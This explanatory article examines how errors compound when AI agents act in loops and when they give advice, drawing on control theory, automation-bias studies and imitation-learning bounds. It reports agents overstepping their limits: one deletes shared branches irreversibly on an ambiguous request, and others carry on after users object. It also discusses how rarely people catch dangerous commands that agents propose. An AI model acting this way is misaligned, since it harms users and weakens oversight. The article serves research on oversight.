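# How errors compound when AI models act in loops and when they give advice

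## What is the difference between giving advice and acting in a loop?

How much harm an AI model's mistake does depends partly on what happens right after it. When a model gives advice, a person can reject it. A model that acts in a loop carries out its own choice, observes the result and chooses again, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the situation at the next. Errors compound when an earlier one makes later ones more numerous, more likely or more harmful. Much of the theory comes from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and autopilots. Compounding has become a practical question for AI because language models now run commands on computers.

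Suppose a company wants a language model to delete dormant customer accounts from a database. In one arrangement, the model writes a command that would delete every account without a login in the past two years, and an employee reads it. The employee remembers that some customers order by phone and never log in, and discards the command, so the mistake wastes only a few minutes.

When the model acts in a loop, it runs the command itself. The database returns a count of 4,000 deleted rows, which looks like success. The model then finds several hundred open orders that no longer belong to any account and cancels them. Cancelling them was fairly sensible given what the model could see by then, but the earlier deletion was a mistake.

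The employee was using an *advisory system*, which makes recommendations that a person decides whether to follow. The model that ran its own command was an *agent*, which chooses and carries out actions over many steps, usually through software tools. It worked in a *closed loop*, where a system's actions change the situation it observes and acts on next. One round of observing, choosing an action and carrying it out is a *step*.

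The *state* is everything that carries over from one step to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines it narrowly, as the text in front of the model plus any lasting memory. A wider definition that also includes files, accounts, prices and financial positions works better for explaining how errors grow. For example, the 4,000 accounts stay deleted even if someone wipes the model's memory.

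A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. It is distinct from the outcome, which is what the run achieved. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The *horizon* of a task is the number of steps it takes. A "time horizon" instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. The evaluation organisation METR credited the model Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks of nearly five hours, but as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out, that figure refers to human working time and does not show how long the model itself ran.

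### The gain of a loop

The simplest model of a loop needs one number for the size of the error, say the count of wrong records in the database, and one rule:

next error = gain × current error + *d*

Here *d* is the new error that each step of the loop adds, and the *gain* is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. If a check at every step restores half of the wrong records, the gain is 0.5. If wrong records stay wrong, it is 1. If every ten wrong records lead the agent to spoil one more, it is 1.1. If the error starts at zero and *d* = 1, the totals are as follows.

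| Gain | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows by 1 each step |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | grows without limit |

With a gain of 0.5, the error goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, where halving removes exactly as much as the new step adds. Any gain from 0 up to but not including 1 has a similar limit, *d* divided by (1 − gain), which is 10 for a gain of 0.9. With a gain of 1.1, the error from the first step alone grows to about 107 by step 50. The total errors for gains of 1 and 1.1 are still fairly close after ten steps, at 10 and 16, but after fifty steps they differ by a factor of 23.

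Real loops are more complicated than the rule above, and their gain can change from step to step. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that engineers can derive a closed loop's behaviour from its parts only in special cases, mainly when the loop is linear, as the rule assumes. Otherwise they have to simulate it. The rule also works much better for errors that build up gradually than for a single disastrous command.

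Still, researchers have fitted the rule to language models. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave models a text to rewrite under fixed constraints (three bullet points, a formal tone, a word limit), then added a new instruction on each turn that conflicted with those constraints. They measured drift as the distance between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the original goal. Their regressions imply a gain of about 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A negative gain means that the error overshoots, so a turn with high drift tends to be followed by one with low drift. Drift levelled off in all three models.

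The estimates are rough. The conversations lasted eight turns, the models are old, and measurement noise pushes a fitted gain towards zero whatever its true value. Another fit, for the smaller Llama with reminders of the constraints, gives a gain of −1.44, which would mean, if taken literally, that the swings widen on every turn. The study is decent evidence that drift in a short conversation does not have to compound. It provides almost no evidence about an agent that deletes records, because a conversation has no state beyond its own transcript.

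### How a loop corrects errors

A gain below 1 is possible because a system in a loop receives the results of its actions, which is why control engineers build loops. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists good properties of feedback, including that it weakens disturbances and makes good systems out of bad components. The bad properties it lists are that feedback may cause instability and lets measurement noise into the system.

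Correcting a forecaster's errors as it runs can make them fade faster or slower. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies a language model that predicts a time series step by step, with an idealised correction that adds the current error back each time. In one dimension, the correction lowers the gain, the factor by which an error is multiplied at each step, by exactly 1. A forecaster with a gain of 1.1, whose errors would have grown without limit, drops to 0.1. But a forecaster with a gain of 0.2, whose errors were already fading, moves to −0.8, and its errors now overshoot and take much longer to die out. The paper offers this as a design principle, not as a guarantee for the full system.

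*Agentic Jackal* (Murali, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the database example. Nine models turned 1,000 plain English requests into search queries for Jira, a program for tracking projects. Each model either wrote its query in a single pass or worked in a loop, where it could run the query on a live system, see whether it returned results, an empty list or an error message, and then revise it. Average accuracy was 62.5% in a single pass and 64.4% with the loop. Seven models improved and two got slightly worse. The loop helped most on terse requests, by 3.9 points, and hardly at all on long, well-specified ones, where models sometimes revised a query that was already right. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

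That is a small gain for the money, and some of it may not come from the loop, since the two conditions also used different prompts. More important for compounding, the searches only read the database, so a bad query could at worst mislead the next attempt. The experiment therefore tests how a loop corrects errors, but leaves out most of the damage a loop can do.

Even there, the loop could fix only the errors that showed up in its observations. On the two hardest kinds of request, ambiguous meaning caused 58% and 68% of the failures. For example, "bugs" could refer to a category of issue or to a word in the text, and a query built on the wrong reading can still run and return a plausible list. Piao, Lee and Park (2025) found the same limit in *LitE-SQL*, where they trained a small model to repair database queries from error messages. On the harder of their two benchmarks, the first round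 of repair helped most, and each later round helped less. Queries that joined the wrong table but ran without an error stayed wrong. The company's agent had the same problem, because a count of 4,000 deleted rows looks the same whether or not they were the right rows.

How well a loop corrects itself depends on the model, the prompt and the harness, which is the software that runs the tools and controls what text the model receives at each step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* attributes recovery from errors to the harness. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies loops where each output becomes the next input, found that the wording of the prompt determined whether successive outputs converged, oscillated or drifted. The model also matters. Murali and colleagues put nine models into the same harness, and the change in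 accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 8.2.

Acting in a loop is not by definition worse than advising. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as models that use tools in a loop based on feedback from their environment. It warns that errors can compound, and it says agents must get "ground truth" from the environment at each step. An advisory system has its own weakness. When the employee overlooks a mistake, the model gets no feedback on the consequences and no chance to correct it.

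### Four features that set loops apart

Whether a given loop corrects errors or multiplies them depends largely on four features.

1. Who can block an action before it takes effect. This may be a person, a piece of software or nobody. Blocking lowers *d*, the new error that gets into the state at each step.
2. How long an error goes unnoticed. With a gain of 1.1, an error has grown 1.6-fold after five steps and 117-fold after fifty.
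3. Whether anyone can undo the action. If nobody can, spotting the error stops further damage but leaves the existing damage in place.
4. Whether the action alters what the system sees or learns next. If it does not, errors may add up, but one error does not cause another.

An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows several of these differences together. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on one laptop. Anthropic classes the action as irreversible and cites it as a case that its automatic screening of agent actions should block. Without such a block, the agent's next listing would make the cleanup look successful, and people might not notice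 the deletion until a colleague looked for a missing branch.

Such actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions one at a time, without access to the sequence each belonged to, but compounding depends on the sequence. If irreversible actions occurred at random, which they surely do not, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

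### Advice that closes a loop

Most real systems fall between the employee with a veto and the agent left alone. Scales of automation date back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, according to a short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails or reaches a risky action, and an observer can watch the logs and press an emergency stop. In control engineering, *Physical AI* (2026) similarly calls the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop control "a design spectrum rather than a dichotomy", since a machine may carry out a pre-planned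 movement inside a slower loop that checks the result.

A system can also move along the scale without any change to its design. If a person approves nearly everything it recommends, its recommendations take effect almost as surely as actions would. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This figure alone does not show that people are careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, and it does not measure how much bad advice people stop. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In sessions without approvals, users no longer block actions beforehand and depend on noticing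 trouble early, which works only for errors that are visible and still reversible.

Advice can also form a loop when its results are used to train the next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges applicants with a high predicted risk a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, and those defaults become training data for the next version of the predictor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which predictions change the environment and the model is then retrained, as common wherever predictions are about people.

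This slower loop also has a gain. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between two versions of a predictor by at most ε × β/γ. ε measures how strongly the data shift when the predictor changes. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) can change, and γ is the function's minimum curvature. If the product is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a single stable predictor. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so each retrained predictor reverses the one before and retraining never converges.

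Each pass through the bank's loop lasts as long as a loan takes to go bad, often months or years. The agents that Murali and colleagues tested took about half a minute per query. The bank's longer delay gives people more time to step in, but it also makes the cause harder to trace, because by then the defaults look like ordinary evidence that the borrowers were risky.

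## How much bad advice do people stop?

Bad advice does harm only if the reader fails to catch it. Suppose 5% of a model's recommendations are wrong. A reader who catches 80% of those errors misses errors in 1% of all recommendations. If the same reader comes to trust the model and catches only 20%, that share rises to 4%. A more accurate model can therefore leave people worse off if they check it less carefully. If 2% of its recommendations are wrong and readers catch 20% of those errors, they miss errors in 1.6% of all recommendations, compared with 1% for the careful reader using the weaker model.

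A lot depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects or corrects. It falls when people show *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

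### Doctors and wrong suggestions

The most direct measurements come from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in the advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist.

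| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the aneurysm study it seems to have protected the most experienced readers completely, though that result rests on only 30 readings per group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures to real clinical work, because the AI in that study was simulated and wrong unusually often. The share of errors that doctors catch in real work could be higher or lower. A tool that is rarely wrong deserves more trust, but its users get less practice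 at spotting errors.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag cancers. The median share of cancers found by the people who read the mammograms fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at those cases.

Some published rates are low partly because they include cases where the AI's advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tissue samples, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Counting only the assessments where the advice was wrong would give a higher rate. The experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times in all, and more than half of those switches were for the worse.

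Language models give advice with fluent explanations and citations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on each of those cases by about 28 points.

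In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer 65% of the time. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's may have helped them keep it.

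That 65% combines two very different sets of cases. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The gap is still worrying, because developers add citations largely so that people can check the answers.

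### Are people and AI better together?

People can also reject good advice, so the share of bad advice they catch does not show whether they improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (both figures are Hedges' *g*).

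The combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain could be due to chance. It mattered more whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat the people by 0.46 when the people were better alone, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

In one of the experiments, for example, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, better models will make this kind of review less useful, because the person will more often be worse at the task than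 the AI. There are signs of this in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

This is weaker evidence against human review than it may seem. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same papers and found that human–AI combinations did somewhat better when people got feedback on outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it may still be well worth having if they stop a serious error, such as the deletion of 4,000 customer accounts.

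### When the reader absorbs the error

Bad advice can also change how its reader judges later cases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in three stages. First, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time.

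In the last stage, new participants judged each set, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they worked with the network, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "sad" and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they were not just copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

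The network's gain, in the sense used in the previous section, was about five, since it increased the bias from 3 points to 15. People then took on about three quarters of that bias, ending up 11.5 points above where they had started. One pass through the network and its readers therefore made the bias almost four times as large, and nearly all of the growth came from training the network. The researchers did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would grow.

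The network's gain also depended on its training data. When the researchers gave it correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad. In a second experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm improved their own estimates. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. People who don't notice that their judgement has shifted have little reason to correct it.

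### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command, which makes each proposed command a piece of advice. The number of requests makes it hard to stop every harmful one. Suppose an agent proposes five harmful commands in a long session, and the user has an 80% chance of catching each. If the chances are independent, the user stops all five only 33% of the time.

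Actual catch rates may be far lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

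Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people are probably more careful with their own projects. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

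According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than error, but a single command is also often harder to judge than a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not given the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

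After enough permission requests, people stop deciding each one separately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a tool should not treat it as evidence of growing trust. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests altogether.

Even an attentive user may get no chance to stop an agent. In 60 of the 695 failures studied in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the user could not step in before it was too late. Some agents finished faster than anyone could react, and others never paused for approval. In another 42 cases, an intervention or handover failed, often because the agent carried on after the user had objected. Most organisations seem to limit how long agents run without a person stepping in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study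 in which 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

In Anthropic's usage data from the previous section, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users check each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

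People don't always interrupt an AI agent because they caught an error. According to The Decoder, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Nobody has reported how many errors they miss.

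Surveys give mixed support for Anthropic's view. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and so did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey does not show whether the approvals led to harm.

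Even people who check an agent's work often miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So the experience that Anthropic measures by counting sessions may not help people find hidden errors.

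Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement also fits the evidence that feedback on outcomes helps. Seeing a failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

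## How fast can errors grow as the steps add up?

A person who reviews advice can stop each mistake separately, but an agent's mistakes all fall within one run. People often estimate the chance of a run without errors as *p* to the power *n*, where *p* is the probability of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps. This assumes that the steps are independent. At 99% per step, the chance falls to half by step 69, and at 99.9%, by step 693.

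Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the formula to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a chance *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*) to the power *n*. *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on LeCun's 2023 keynote at MIT, records the argument. On a later slide, LeCun (2024) called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, also attributes it to Dziri and colleagues (2023).

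The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can repair them. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

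The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it leaves out one of the main ways that errors compound, which is that an early error can make later ones more likely. Under this assumption, the expected number of errors grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The chance of success falls steeply because the formula counts a run with even one error as a complete failure.

### Unequal errors and temporary errors

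Some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* divides them into a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, and a majority that grammar and context almost determine. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are always right. The answer is then correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate. Having few key tokens helps less if their number grows in proportion to the answer's length, because the chance of success then still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

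Letting the system recover from errors changes the result more. Miranda proposes a model in which a system can go off track and come back. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 20% chance of returning at each step once it is off, the chance of being off track follows the rule for loops from the first section, with a gain of 0.79 and 0.01 of new error per step. That chance settles at 0.01 divided by 0.21, or about 5%, however long the run is. Under the original formula, the chance of still being on track is 37% after 100 steps and close to zero after 1,000. Miranda suggests fitting both models to systems that work with a strict checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs, but has not reported results.

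In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. Another replied that the real difficulty is learning from examples of correct behaviour, which don't show how to recover from a mistake. On this view, a model should be able to keep writing grammatically indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. Recovering from mistakes should be harder when writing scientific papers, because scientists rarely publish their wrong turns. Robotics researchers had worked on the same problem for years.

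### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

In *imitation learning*, a system uses recordings of an expert doing a task to learn a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each situation. A language model that learns to predict the next token of human text does much the same thing, with each token as an action. The method's weakness is that the recordings contain only situations the expert got into.

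*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light from recordings of human drivers. The drivers look at the light and the pedestrians, but their previous action predicts their next one almost perfectly, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A simple learner therefore learns to repeat the previous action. This rule scores very well on the recordings, but if the car once fails to brake on the road, that mistake becomes an input to its next decision, so the car keeps driving.

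*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much loss can build up when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would also reach, and that each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. Its first error may lead to a situation the expert never reached, where its training provides no guarantee, so in the worst case every remaining step is bad. In a task of *T* steps, a first error at step 1 can therefore add *T* to the loss, one at step 2 can add *T* − 1, and so on down to 1 at the last step. Multiplying each by ε and adding them up gives about ε*T*²/2. The published bound is the looser ε*T*², so a task twice as long can have four times the loss.

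The table gives the expected number of bad steps for an error rate of 0.1%. In the first case, each step is a separate question, so a wrong answer affects nothing else. In the second, each error leads to three bad steps before the system recovers. In the third, every step after the first error is bad.

| Steps | Separate answers | Repaired within three steps | Never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
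| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 368 |

The error rate per step is the same throughout the table. At 100 steps, leaving errors unrepaired makes the expected harm 49 times as large as for separate answers, and at 1,000 steps, 368 times as large. The growth eventually slows because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps in the run.

The quadratic bound is a worst case. Most tasks will produce fewer errors, but some come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system learns to predict a sequence from the correct previous output, but then has to predict from its own previous output. At an error rate of 0.1%, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, close to the 4.9 in the table.

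### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner performs the task and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the training data cover the situations that the learner's errors lead to.

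DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain imitation, more laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes successive policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling altogether after 15 rounds.

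In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one because no recording of the expert showed how to get free. More recordings didn't help, but iterative methods such as DAgger did, because the imitator got stuck during training and the expert labeled those situations with the actions that would free it.

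The benefit was much smaller in a third test on handwriting. A program read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. It identified 82% of letters correctly when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it had trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues note that only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier predictions. A wrong guess didn't change the image of the next letter, whereas drifting off course in the kart test changed the images the program received next.

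The theory behind DAgger also shows when recovery makes errors grow more slowly. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so a low *u* means that mistakes are easy to repair. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over *T* steps is at most *u* × *T* × ε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most linearly with *T*. With *u* = 3, an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is 0.3, as in the table.

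If even the expert can't undo the damage, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. In the first section's example of the deleted customer accounts, *u* depends on whether the company has a backup. Better training could make the deletion less likely but not easier to reverse.

DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the learner reaches, and the number of rounds in its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The guarantee requires that some policy available to the learner does well on all the collected situations, and more labels won't help much if none does.

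### Can plain imitation be enough?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that imitation without this extra interaction can do much better than the quadratic bound. Their result concerns learners that minimise *logarithmic loss*, the standard measure in training language models. This loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. The sum of the losses over a run measures how unlikely the whole run was under the model, so the learner is in effect fitting complete demonstrations.

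In a simple case, the limit on a learner's error does not depend on the number of steps in a run. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner watches the expert complete 1,000 runs and keeps a policy that matches all of them. A policy that departs from the expert in 2% of runs has about a 1 in 600 million chance of matching all 1,000. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy this bad matches them all is below 0.2%, and this holds for runs of any length because the calculation uses only the share of runs in which a policy departs from the expert.

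The harm from a departure depends on the task. If every later step can be bad, the harm can be as large as *T*, and the expected harm grows linearly with the horizon. If the run as a whole either succeeds or fails, the harm is at most 1, and the expected harm doesn't depend on the horizon.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they fix the error rate per step as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*, which reduces the overall growth from *T*² to *T*. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, which included Atari video games, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow as the task got longer, and in Atari it shrank slightly.

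The result requires the learner to use one set of parameters for every step. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies would multiply at every step, and the result would again depend on the horizon. The result also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, which is a much stronger condition.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies the case where none of the models available to the learner matches the expert exactly. It compares the learned model's error with that of the best available model. With ordinary next-token prediction, the ratio of the first error to the second can grow with the length of the sequence. A more robust version keeps the ratio roughly proportional to the length, and the paper proves that no objective of this type can do better in the worst case. Other methods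 could in principle keep the ratio constant, but the computation may be impractical.

The best policy for a weaker learner may also differ from the expert's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a learner who can't "walk on a tightrope" as well as the expert. Such a learner shouldn't practise only where the expert walks, and the paper proves that training on a broader set of situations helps. DAgger gets some of this breadth from the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

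### Why continuous actions can be much worse

A learner can match the expert exactly when it chooses between braking and accelerating, but when it chooses a steering angle, it will nearly always be slightly off. Counting mistakes is then useless because almost every step contains one, so the analysis has to track whether the small errors shrink or grow.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of a learner that imitates an expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. In some of these systems, the learner's error in use over *T* steps is at least a constant times 1.05 to the power *T* times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's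 data, until it reaches a cap. Over 100 steps, 1.05 to the power *T* is about 130.

The result holds when the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and can't experiment or question the expert after the demonstrations. Its policy must also be smooth, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions. The policy may use only the current state, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state. If all these conditions are met, the result holds whichever algorithm produced the policy.

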